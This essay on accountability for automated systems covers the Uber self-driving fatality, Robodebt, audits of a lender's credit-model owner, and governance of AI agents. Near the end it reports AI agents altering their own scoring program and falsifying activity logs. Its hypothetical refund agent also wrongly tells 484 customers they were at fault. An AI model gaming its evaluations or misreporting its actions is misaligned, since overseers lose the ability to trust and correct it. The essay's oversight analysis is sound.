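On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching between classifications. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before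 the impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving.

Vasquez was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The investigators gave her distraction as the probable cause, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. They also blamed Uber for assessing its risks badly, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The company had cut the crew of each car from two to one a few months earlier. It had cameras on its operators but rarely checked the footage.

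In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The investigators did not publish their conclusions about the company until that November. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms. None of the managers who decided to use only one operator per car faced charges.

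It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible for neglecting a duty she was able to perform. It is much harder to defend holding only her responsible. A second operator might have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away.

### Whether learning machines leave nobody responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He assumes that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour, and that nobody, including the manufacturer, can fully predict a machine that learns. He concludes that such machines will cause some harms for which no one is fairly responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises the argument as a choice for society between banning such machines and living with the gap.

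Robodebt can't support this argument, because the system didn't use machine learning. It did a division that anyone could check by hand, and Mason foresaw the errors before the scheme began. For years nobody seemed responsible, because many people had been involved and some of them concealed what they knew. So an organisation's failure to find a responsible person is poor evidence that there isn't one.

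Uber's software had learned from data, and nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of its classifications of Herzberg. The case supports Matthias's premise about prediction but weakens his premise about control. Uber's managers knew that the system would sometimes fail to recognise what was in front of it, which is why they employed safety operators. They could decide how many people sat in the car, whether the Volvo's brakes stayed on, and whether anyone watched the footage. They therefore had plenty of control over the risk, even though they couldn't predict the particular error. A better example for Matthias would be a system that kept learning in use and, despite careful testing and monitoring, did harm that no competent person would have anticipated.

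Elish argues that control over an automated system is spread among many people and machines, but courts and the public still look for a single operator to blame, as they would after an ordinary crash. The blame then falls on the nearest human, which protects the company and its technology.

The Uber case fits Elish's idea better than any other well-known accident, though not perfectly. Elish had in mind people with little control, but Vasquez could brake the car. Anyone's attention would have drifted after hours of watching a car that mostly drove itself, but she looked away from the road for about a third of the trip.

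Robodebt seems to contradict Elish, because the adverse findings were against senior officials and not the staff who answered the telephones. But reaching those findings took a Royal Commission, with 303 hours of hearings and 115 witnesses. Before then, the scheme had blamed the nearest humans, the recipients, unless they could prove they were not at fault, even though they had no control over the calculation.

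Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as several practices, including judging someone's character, asking for reasons and imposing consequences, and argues that if one is unsuitable, another will usually be available. Robodebt gives his premise some support. The government repaid people without waiting for proof of who was at fault, and officials had to give their reasons under questioning even when no punishment could follow.

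But a practice can exist in principle and still fail the people who were harmed. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) describes how the welfare agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, in 2017. The title is her verdict on the decision not to seek criminal charges. Officials had explained themselves in 35 days of private hearings, but that would be little comfort to her. Uber's managers had to explain themselves even less. The federal investigators could question the company and recommend changes, but it is not their job to assign blame or liability.

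Both cases therefore count against the idea that nobody could fairly have been held accountable. Mason's email and Uber's staffing decision each point to identifiable people with a case to answer, but no forum could make them answer while it still mattered.

### Scapegoats

The usual objection to naming individuals is that it produces scapegoats. An organisation can blame the person named and carry on as before. The objection applies to both dishonest officials and distracted operators. The National Anti-Corruption Commission lists the main causes of Withnell's conduct as his staff's "profound ignorance" of social security law, their failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, a rushed timetable, and Golightly's pressure to meet it. If the public remembers only that two officials lied, it will miss most of these causes. The report also allowed others to claim vindication. On the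 day it appeared, Morrison (2026) welcomed it in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* as clearing him of misleading Cabinet.

Defenders of personal accountability can reply that the organisation should stay liable too. After the failed migration at TSB, British regulators fined both the bank and its chief information officer. An organisation that has to pay whatever happens gains less by blaming a junior employee.

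This reply fails when the organisation can pay without changing anything. Taxpayers, including many who had received false debts, covered the cost of Robodebt. A settlement can also end the questioning early. The Australian government settled the class action in 2020 without admitting liability, and the Royal Commission came only after a change of government. Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, so they never questioned its managers in court. A prosecutor who thinks the case against a company is weak may still charge an employee, as happened in Arizona.

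Another reply is to judge people by what they could have known when they made the decision. The FCA already treats senior managers this way, and the same standard would protect Ruth Hanley from being judged in hindsight. It would protect Ryman's department much less, because the department had the 13.06% figure and the written objections. Uber's managers had warnings too. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing programme, emailed executives that the cars were often in accidents and that some operators seemed to lack proper vetting or training.

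However, this standard can reward people for not finding out. Ryman was safer with no answer from the lawyers than he would have been with a bad one. In principle, Thompson's test addresses this because it does not excuse negligent ignorance, but the forum may need proof of something worse than negligence. An Australian judge who examined the class action wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption body had a similar problem because incompetence does not amount to corruption.

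A third possibility is to assign the most responsibility to those who had the most power to change what happened. Uber's executives would then bear more of it than Vasquez, and Morrison and Campbell more than Ryman. This is the best protection against scapegoating, because an organisation can't satisfy it by blaming someone junior.

Holding the powerful person responsible is harder to justify when that person didn't know about the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that Morrison, who had 51 proposals to take through the committee in a few weeks, had to rely on his department's assurances. Excusing him for that reason would let other busy ministers use the same defence, leaving responsibility with the officials who wrote the brief. But holding ministers responsible for deceptions they had no realistic chance of detecting would make them scapegoats.

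Who had the most power also depends on the period considered. Vasquez had more power over the car than anyone else at Uber in the last five seconds before the crash, but she had almost none during the previous six months, when her managers could have changed nearly everything about her job.

An organisation can make it harder for powerful people to plead ignorance by deciding beforehand what they must be told. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on the point go to ministers with the proposal. By February 2026 the government had adopted both rules. A minister who has the advice can't later claim that somebody left it out of the summary. The lender could do the same by sending Hanley the reviewers' original notes about applicants with two jobs as well as the monthly summary.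 But she would need new evidence every month, because a credit model can go wrong with any update, while a legal opinion on a fixed rule stays useful until the law or the rule changes.

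## What evidence would show that a named person controls the system?

Ruth Hanley could read every note the reviewers write and still not control the lender's model. Her stop button might not work, she might not understand the notes, or her bonus might depend on leaving the model running. An auditor must first decide what control consists of, and can then look for evidence that the lender would struggle to produce if Hanley lacked control.

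### Two accounts of control

Much of the thinking on this question began with autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can be "in the loop" without controlling anything that matters. Someone whose whole job is to push a button when a light goes on affects the outcome but has too little information to make a choice. They propose two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

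Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts had been different in a way that matters, the system would have behaved differently. One image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

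The lender can test tracking with Hanley's paired applications. If adding a second salary doesn't change the score, the model isn't using a fact that she wants it to count. But if the lender's policy is to count income from only one employer, the score shouldn't change. The system is then doing what the policy owner intended, even though it still rejects the nurse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have full control of a system and use it badly. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war.

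Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must be able to understand both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the lender, nobody would meet the condition if the vendor's engineer knew that the March update changed how the model reads payslips and Hanley knew that she answers for the declines, but the two never spoke.

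Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, so Hanley can control the declines without signing them. A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice, as a driver too drunk to steer is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, an owner who takes the job without checking whether she can stop the model has a weak excuse when she later finds that she can't.

These conditions are hard to audit because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should follow and how reliably it must respond to them. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity and make the idea easier to apply.

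Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer conditions that are easier to turn into questions. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only with all four of the following:

- causal power, meaning that the person can change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough to see when to act and how;
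- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

On their account, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible. They add the fourth because a person can be fully responsible for a job and do it badly on purpose. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

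Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't try to settle how much is enough. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) points out that Sterz and colleagues haven't validated the conditions empirically as a universal test. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives the conditions some indirect support. In that experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw less of a causal link between themselves and a drone crash. But these findings concern feelings, and Hanley could feel in control of a model even if its stop button were broken.

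### What Hanley's commitment still lacks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a shorter test, which they wrote for AI laboratories but also want hospitals and banks to use. An organisation that claims to have control must provide four things: an identifiable owner, the date the arrangement took or will take effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop mechanism that someone has used or that independent observers have seen tested. If nobody has used or tested the mechanism, the organisation can still pass by saying so. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the answer.

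Hanley's public commitment names her but has no start date. Its numbers (ten errors, 20 complaints, one working day) are limits she has promised to respect, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want results, such as how many decisions people challenged and how many changed afterwards. Nobody has tried her stop button. An outsider could find that she had broken the commitment, but can't yet tell whether she is able to keep it.

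### Evidence for each condition

The simplest test of causal power is to have Hanley stop the model while an auditor watches. She should use her own login because, as Jarmak notes, a demonstration by an administrator doesn't show that the accountable person has control. The auditor then submits test applications through the website, a branch and the overnight batch, and checks that the model can't decline any of them. Jarmak audited one of her own approval queues, which was meant to hold certain decisions for a person, and found that scripts could bypass it because components were missing. In another of her systems, a safeguard stopped blocking changes whenever a program it needed wasn't installed. An auditor who read only the written procedures would probably have missed both faults.

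The drill should last long enough to show whether Hanley can stop the model and still get the files assessed. Stopping it for one working hour leaves about 75 files unassessed, more than the five reviewers can assess from scratch in a day, so she will have a backlog if the temporary staff don't arrive.

A successful drill shows that the button works, but other people might still be changing the model without telling Hanley. The auditor can check by comparing the software's change log with her dated decisions. If the log lists 14 changes in a year and she approved or knew about nine, five happened outside her control. The log has to come from the system itself, because her office could list only the changes it knew about.

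To assess epistemic access, the auditor can start with access records. These show whether the named person opened the monthly figures before the risk committee met, and whether she could see separate results for people with two jobs. They don't show whether she understood the figures, so the auditor should also interview her without giving her time to prepare. The auditor can ask which applicants the model gets wrong most often, what the last update changed, and how she would find out if the model stopped counting second salaries. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but if she can't answer the last question, she is unlikely to notice the fault in time.

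Jarmak suggests asking several people the same questions, such as who could have stopped an action at each stage, who can reverse it, and what happens if that person is away. If Hanley says the vendor can restore the previous version and the vendor says only the lender's engineer can, the lender learns of the disagreement before it has to restore anything. Jarmak takes the method from Suryana and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features and found gaps between what they expected the car to do and what it did. The auditor can also use the interview to test tracing, by asking Hanley whether the people she declines would be right to blame her for a fault.

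Self-control depends partly on working conditions. Sterz and colleagues mention severe sleep deprivation and jobs so dull that anyone's mind would wander. At the lender, this is a bigger concern for the duty manager who handles fraud freezes at three in the morning than for Hanley. The auditor can check the rota, count the alarms in each shift, and find out what happens when nobody answers one. If the faulty detection rule keeps running, the software's default determines the outcome.

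Intentions are the hardest to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that good design may not stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates, but can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look less suitable. Hanley has a similar conflict if 30% of her bonus depends on keeping bad loans down and none of it on avoiding wrongful declines. Her contract and targets can show whether she has this conflict, but not what she will do under pressure.

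Her responses to objections are more revealing. Suppose the lender's independent challenger sent her 20 written objections last year, and she changed her decision after six of them. That is good evidence that objections have some effect. If she changed none, all 20 objections may have been wrong, and the auditor needs to read some of them to find out. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose a similar record for AI laboratories, think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is better evidence of control than the number of stops. Frequent stops may mean that the supervision is good, or that too many faults get past the earlier checks. The objections must also be dated before the decision, since a lender could otherwise add them afterwards to look open-minded.

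### From an organisation chart to an intervention

The table ranks the evidence roughly by how hard it would be to produce if Hanley had no control, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation chart or register | That nobody has the job | Whether she can do anything |
| Contract, pay and targets | An obvious financial reason to ignore faults | What she does in practice |
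| Access records | That she never opened the figures | Whether she understood them |
| Unprepared interview | That she doesn't know the model's limits or her own role | Whether she would act |
| Change log matched to her decisions | That others change the model without her | Whether she thought about what she approved |
| Observed stop drill | A dead button or a missing budget | Whether she would notice a real fault |
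| Decisions altered after a challenge | That objections have no effect | Whether she would act without one |
| Observed intervention that changed outcomes | That she can't notice, understand and stop a real fault | Whether she could handle a different one |

For example, the model might fail the weekly paired-application test on a Tuesday morning, and Hanley might stop it within an hour. The lender would then reopen the roughly 3,100 declines made since the previous Tuesday's test and offer loans to 70 of the applicants. These steps would leave separate records in the test results, the model's log, the letters and the loan accounts, so the lender would find it difficult to fabricate the whole intervention.

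But a lender with a good model might go years without a serious fault, and it would be unreasonable to mark Hanley down for that. She then has to rely on the weaker evidence, most of which the lender can collect at any time.

### Why the override rate proves little

The lender may prefer to publish its override rate, the share of the model's proposals that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate and looks like a measure of human control. Suppose reviewers overturn 12 of the model's 600 proposed declines each day, a rate of 2%. All three situations below would produce that rate.

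| Model's error rate | Wrong declines proposed | Wrong declines caught | Correct declines overturned | Override rate | Wrong declines sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 12 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 0 | 2% | 48 |
| 2% | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2% | 12 |

In the first row, the reviewers catch every error. In the second, they catch a fifth of them, so 48 people a day get the wrong letter. In the third, they catch nothing and make 12 new mistakes by approving loans to people who probably can't repay them.

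If *e* is the model's error rate, *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct declines that they wrongly overturn, then:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The override rate alone can't determine three unknowns, but it becomes useful once the lender has measured the model's error rate separately. In its table of conditions for human review, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the two. A reviewer who never overrides a model with known errors isn't reviewing. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers change 2% of its proposals, they catch at most a fifth of its errors.

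Hanley's auditors already collect most of the data she needs. Each month they recheck 200 declines that reviewers have signed. Her published limit would allow ten errors in that sample, or 5%. At that rate, about 29 of the 588 declines that reviewers sign each day would be wrong. Even if all 12 of the day's overrides were right, the reviewers would be catching only 12 of about 41 errors, or 29%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 43%. Hanley could therefore keep her promise while the reviewers missed most of the model's mistakes.

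### Sixty planted errors

To measure detection directly, the auditor needs files whose correct answers it already knows. Other industries already run such tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratories don't.

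The auditor could write 60 applications from fictional people who should get a loan, and attach a proposed decline to each. No real applicant would lose a loan if a reviewer missed the error. Over a month of 22 working days, an average of fewer than three of each day's 600 files would be planted.

If the reviewers catch 45 of the 60 files, their detection rate is 75%, but with so few files the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 63% to 84%. A risk committee that required a rate of at least 70% couldn't tell from this result whether the reviewers had met it. With 240 files and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 69% to 80%, which still includes rates just below 70%.

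The average can also hide a poor result on the error that matters most. If the reviewers caught 39 of 40 files with a wrong address or an old debt, but only six of 20 with a missing salary, they would score 75% overall but 30% on missing salaries, the error that affected the nurse. The auditor should therefore report each type of error separately, even though 20 files give only a rough estimate.

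A reviewer who overturned every decline would catch all 60 errors, so the auditor also has to weigh detection against false alarms. The auditor should recheck a sample of real overrides to see how many were right.

A recent test of AI reviewers illustrates both problems. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false positives, and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. Human loan reviewers may do better or worse, but some of the lender's planted files should have something missing. For example, the bank statement could show two salaries while the reviewer's screen shows only one payslip.

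### Testing the owner separately

Even if the reviewers caught all 60 errors, the auditor would have learned little about whether Hanley controls the system. She can stop the model, which the reviewers can't do, but she rarely sees the files they correct. Given enough time, the reviewers could do excellent work while she had no real control. Alternatively, she might know that they overlook most missing salaries and have added an automatic check for second employers. Their poor result would then be partly evidence that she does control the system.

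For reviewers, the auditor needs the detection rate, the time spent on each file, and proof that a changed decision reaches the customer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This makes it possible to count real disagreements and prevents the recommendation from influencing what reviewers notice. Recording these judgements takes time, though, and the lender's reviewers can already properly check only 150 of the 600 files, so they could do it only for a sample.

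Pistillo and colleagues propose a separate test for people who authorise major decisions: give them deliberately flawed proposals and count how many they reject. The auditor could send Hanley a fictional vendor update with good overall results and a table near the end showing that the model no longer responds to second salaries. If she approves it, the auditor steps in before anyone installs anything.

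An owner makes far fewer decisions than a reviewer, so an auditor might test her only four times a year. That is too few to produce a meaningful percentage, and one failure might be bad luck or a serious weakness. The auditor should instead describe each test in full, including what the owner read, whom she asked and why she made her decision.

### How many people a fault reaches

A slow response from the owner affects far more people than one mistake by a reviewer. The auditor can estimate how many with a simple formula:

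exposure = decisions per hour × (hours to detect the fault + hours to stop the system)

The lender's 600 declines a day average 25 an hour. If the lender takes 48 hours to detect a fault and four more to stop the model, the faulty system declines 1,300 people in that time. If the missing-salary fault produces 300 wrong declines among the 13,200 in a month, about 30 of those 1,300 people should have had a loan. The lender doesn't know which 30, so it has to recheck all 1,300.

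The auditor should time both how long it takes to detect a fault and how long it takes to stop the model. In Hanley's case, halving the time to stop the model would spare 50 people, while halving the time to detect the fault would spare 600. A drill in which the auditor tells Hanley to press the button therefore tests the less important part. In other systems, stopping may take longest. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to end the run.

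Hanley runs her paired applications once a week, so a fault could go unnoticed for five working days, and she allows herself one more to stop the model. In the worst case, the model would issue 3,600 declines in that time. Testing every day would reduce this to 1,200 and add very little work, since software can submit the applications.

The formula also shows when stopping the system would not help. Joan Tierney's credit-limit cuts all take effect in one night, so evidence that she controls the system has to come from before the run, such as a batch she cancelled after finding errors in the sample.

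### Staged drills, recognisable tests and rare failures

All of these tests can mislead, and a lender that wants to look good can stage them. If the managers know the date of a drill, they can have an engineer waiting by the phone and the temporary reviewers already at their desks. The auditor should choose the date at random and tell only the chair of the risk committee. Some drills should happen while Hanley is on holiday, so that her deputy has to act. These measures prevent most of the staging, but a drill still can't show whether Hanley would stop the model when she wasn't sure it was faulty and a stop would cost the lender money.

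Reviewers may recognise planted files. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The lender should therefore treat 75% as optimistic. The auditor can base the planted files on real ones and compare how long reviewers spend on each kind. If reviewers take six minutes over planted files and three over the rest, they have probably learned to spot the planted ones.

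A reviewer who thinks any file might be a test may check all of them more carefully. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting faults partly to keep reviewers in the habit of checking. The extra care is good for customers, but it makes the test results a poor guide to how reviewers behave when there are no tests. A lender that plants faults all year round avoids this problem because its reviewers are then tested under their normal conditions.

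Once a measure affects pay or reputation, people will aim for it. A target for overrides would encourage reviewers to overturn sound decisions. If the lender counted decisions changed after a challenge, managers could submit poor drafts and then correct them. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect people to start gaming such numbers as soon as they matter. The lender can make gaming harder by changing the planted errors every quarter, rechecking a sample of the overrides, and keeping all of these figures out of bonus calculations, but it probably can't prevent it altogether.

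The objection about rare failures is harder to answer. If Hanley passes 12 monthly drills in a row, the chance that her stop fails on a given day could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Rare faults in the model are just as hard to find. If a fault affects one decline in 1,000, it wrongs about 13 people a month, but a random sample of 200 declines has only an 18% chance of including any of them.

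More testing helps only slowly. To guard against faults nobody has thought of, the lender needs limits that work before anyone notices a problem. For example, it could set the software to halt if the model proposes more than 900 declines in a day, and to stay off until Hanley and the risk committee agree to restart it. The auditor can test that limit without knowing what fault might trigger it.

### An audit for the lender

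An auditor who doesn't report to Hanley could carry out the following audit in about three months.

1. **Set the standard first.** Before any testing, the risk committee writes down what counts as failure. It might choose a detection rate whose 95% interval extends below 60%, an exposure above 1,500 declines, or any change to the model that Hanley didn't know about.
2. **Check the appointment.** The auditor confirms Hanley's name, start date, deputy and written powers, and reads her contract for targets that reward her for ignoring faults.
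3. **Match the changes.** The auditor takes a year of changes from the software's own log and looks for Hanley's decision or notice of each one. The access records should show what she had read by then.
4. **Interview without warning.** Hanley, her deputy, a reviewer and the engineer each answer the same questions separately, and the auditor compares their answers.
5. **Test the reviewers.** Over one month, the auditor plants 60 wrong declines, reports detection for each type of error, and rechecks 100 of the month's real overrides.
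6. **Test the owner.** On dates that Hanley doesn't know, the auditor adds 20 fictional complaints about missing second salaries, each with a matching file. The auditor times how long the pattern takes to reach her and how long she takes to stop the model, then calculates the exposure. The model stays off for an hour while the auditor tries every route around the stop.
7. **Read the objections.** The auditor reads all of the past year's written challenges and counts the decisions that changed before they took effect. If Hanley stopped the model for a real fault, the auditor checks what happened to the customers.
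8. **Repair the role or move it.** These are the two options Jarmak gives when someone has more responsibility than control. If Hanley failed because she lacked a power, a report or enough staff, the lender provides it within a month and the auditor repeats that test. If the lender won't provide it, it must name whoever does have that control as the decision owner, and print that person's job title on the decline letters.

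## Who can be named when AI agents act, or when a laboratory releases a model?

The lender can audit Ruth Hanley because its model only scores applications, and somebody can count and recheck the results. An AI agent chooses among its tools, so one instruction may lead to a payment today and a letter or a changed account record tomorrow. A person writes the instruction and grants the permissions once. After that, nobody approves most actions individually, and people asked to do so would soon be approving actions they had no time to check.

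People can still be accountable for the conditions they set before an agent starts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes two such conditions: what the agent is able to do, which depends on its tools and permissions, and how freely it can choose its own steps.

### A refund agent from instruction to harm

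Suppose the lender charges cardholders £12 for a late payment, and in January it sets up an agent to refund fees the lender should not have charged. Farah Aziz, the complaints manager, writes the instruction. The agent must refund the fee if the lender's error made the payment late, refund no more than the £5,000 a day that the finance manager allows, and leave no refund request open overnight. An engineer lets the agent read card accounts, pay refunds, close requests and write to customers. It handles about 60 requests a day and does this well for months.

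In May, Aziz leaves for another firm. On 20 July the lender's payment system fails, and 900 customers who paid on time are charged anyway. They all ask for refunds the next day. The agent pays 416 of them, which uses £4,992 of its £5,000. It can't pay the other 484 and isn't allowed to leave requests open, so it closes those requests and tells each customer in writing that the late payment was their own fault. The missed payments stay on their credit files. An alert about the unusual number of refusals goes to Aziz's old mailbox.

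Someone was responsible, or should have been, for each thing that went wrong, even though nobody chose to refuse those 484 people and the agent never exceeded its spending limit.

| What a person can own | Who owned it | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aziz, who wrote the instruction | A rule for days when the money runs out before the requests do |
| Permissions | The engineer who granted them | No right to refuse a customer without a person's approval |
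| Spending limit | The finance manager | An order to hold the remaining requests once the agent reaches the limit |
| Monitoring | Aziz until May, then nobody | Alerts that go to whoever holds the post now |
| Stop | The engineer on duty, who saw no alert | A second recipient for every alert |

The spending limit protected only the lender, because a refusal costs the lender nothing. A better limit would also have capped the number of refusals per day.

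Aziz should explain the instruction, but not what happened in the two months after she left. Joan Tierney, the head of cards, is the natural person to answer for that period and for the refusals as a whole. The lender's register doesn't list her as responsible because it has no row for refused refunds. Everyone thought of the agent as a tool for paying people and didn't notice that it was also making decisions against them. An organisation that registers its agents should therefore list the kinds of decision each agent can make and link each kind to a decision owner.

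### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's press release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework gives guidance to organisations that deploy agents, and IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented.

Two of its recommendations would have helped the cardholders. It advises organisations to require human approval before irreversible actions, including sending communications, and to deny an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. Under either rule, the 484 letters would not have been sent until somebody had read them.

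Another recommendation is that, as a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This is less strict than it sounds. Aziz was allowed to close requests, but she would have closed perhaps 60 in a day, and after the first ten she would probably have wondered why so many customers were complaining about the same night. The permission had been fairly safe because she worked slowly, and the agent had the same permission but worked much faster.

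The framework is also loose about who answers for an agent. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Only the user is a person. A supervising agent can't explain itself to a customer or lose a bonus, and naming a department brings back the problem of many hands. If the refund agent started ten smaller agents to write the letters, the framework would allow each to be tied to the refund agent, but a person would still have to answer for the refund agent itself. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems struggle when agents create other agents or act for several people with different permissions.

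Some of the companies that contributed case studies are more definite. PwC Singapore has one team that builds and monitors its report-drafting agents and another that advises on risk, but a "use case owner" remains accountable for using the agents responsibly. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

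Terminal 3, a data privacy company, has the closest thing to a signed delegation. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that covers only that run and defines which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. The director therefore has to make a new decision every month, and an auditor can find out who made it. Like the refund agent's ceiling, the cap on total transfers would stop the agent from paying out too much, but not from underpaying somebody.

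These are the companies' own accounts of their systems, and Terminal 3 sells technology of this kind. They show that such arrangements are possible, but not how well they work when something goes wrong.

### What an owner field proves

Software for managing agents' identities can record who is responsible for each agent. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which IMDA gives as an example, distinguishes an agent's owner, who looks after it technically, from its sponsor, who answers for its purpose and for whether it should still exist. The distinction is useful because the engineer who can repair the refund agent may not know whether the lender still needs it.

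An entry in such a field proves only that a person or an automatic process put a name there. The person named may not have agreed to it, may not know what the agent can do, and may be unable to stop it. After May, the entry wouldn't have proved that Aziz still worked for the lender.

The register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would require more for each agent: a named owner, a one-line purpose in that owner's words, only the permissions necessary for that purpose, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless somebody renews it. They compare this to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited control in writing and can be revoked. They also cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues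 advise treating its figures as rough.

An expiry date would have stopped the refund agent before the outage. If Aziz had renewed it for three months in early April, it would have expired in early July. Sixty requests a day would then have piled up, and somebody would have asked why. Without an expiry date, the better an agent works, the longer it can run without anyone noticing that its owner has gone.

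Expiry could switch off Colin Mayhew's fraud detection just because he forgot to renew it, and an owner with 80 agents to renew may approve them all in five minutes. The lender could reduce both problems by comparing the register with its staff list every night. When an owner leaves, a named deputy would have a week to accept each agent in writing, after reading its instruction and last month's results. If nobody accepted an agent, it would stop unless it was essential, in which case the head of fraud's manager would have to take it over. Automatically transferring every agent to the leaver's manager would keep the owner field filled, but that manager might never have heard of the refund agent.

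The agent also shouldn't write its own log. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing altered the program that scored them and falsified records of their activity, according to a UN scientific panel's brief cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues.

### When the agent belongs to the customer

So far only the lender has had an agent, but a cardholder might have one too, which notices the £12 fee and asks for it back. If the lender's agent offers £6 and the cardholder's agent accepts, the lender needs to know whether the cardholder authorised a settlement for half the fee.

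British regulators have begun to plan for this. *The Mills Review* (2026) recommends that the FCA consider setting minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. These agents would need valid instructions and a verifiable mandate that states its scope, limits and how the customer can revoke it. Addleshaw Goddard explains that this requires two identities, one for the person who grants the authority and another for the agent that uses it. Britain does not currently define agent identity. Parts of the market are setting their own standards, and the review warns that these may not work together.

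The review considers four ways to build a framework, including an international protocol and one for the whole British economy. Its preferred option is to develop standards within the FCA's existing work on open finance, which lets customers share their financial data with other firms. It acknowledges that agents may spread before the standards they need are ready.

In October the FCA said its planned framework would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. According to Legal 500, the FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. If an employee had found the 484 letters before they went out, the lender might have had a near-miss to report. The customers would never have known, so a reporting duty may be the only way for outsiders to learn that the agent was unsafe.

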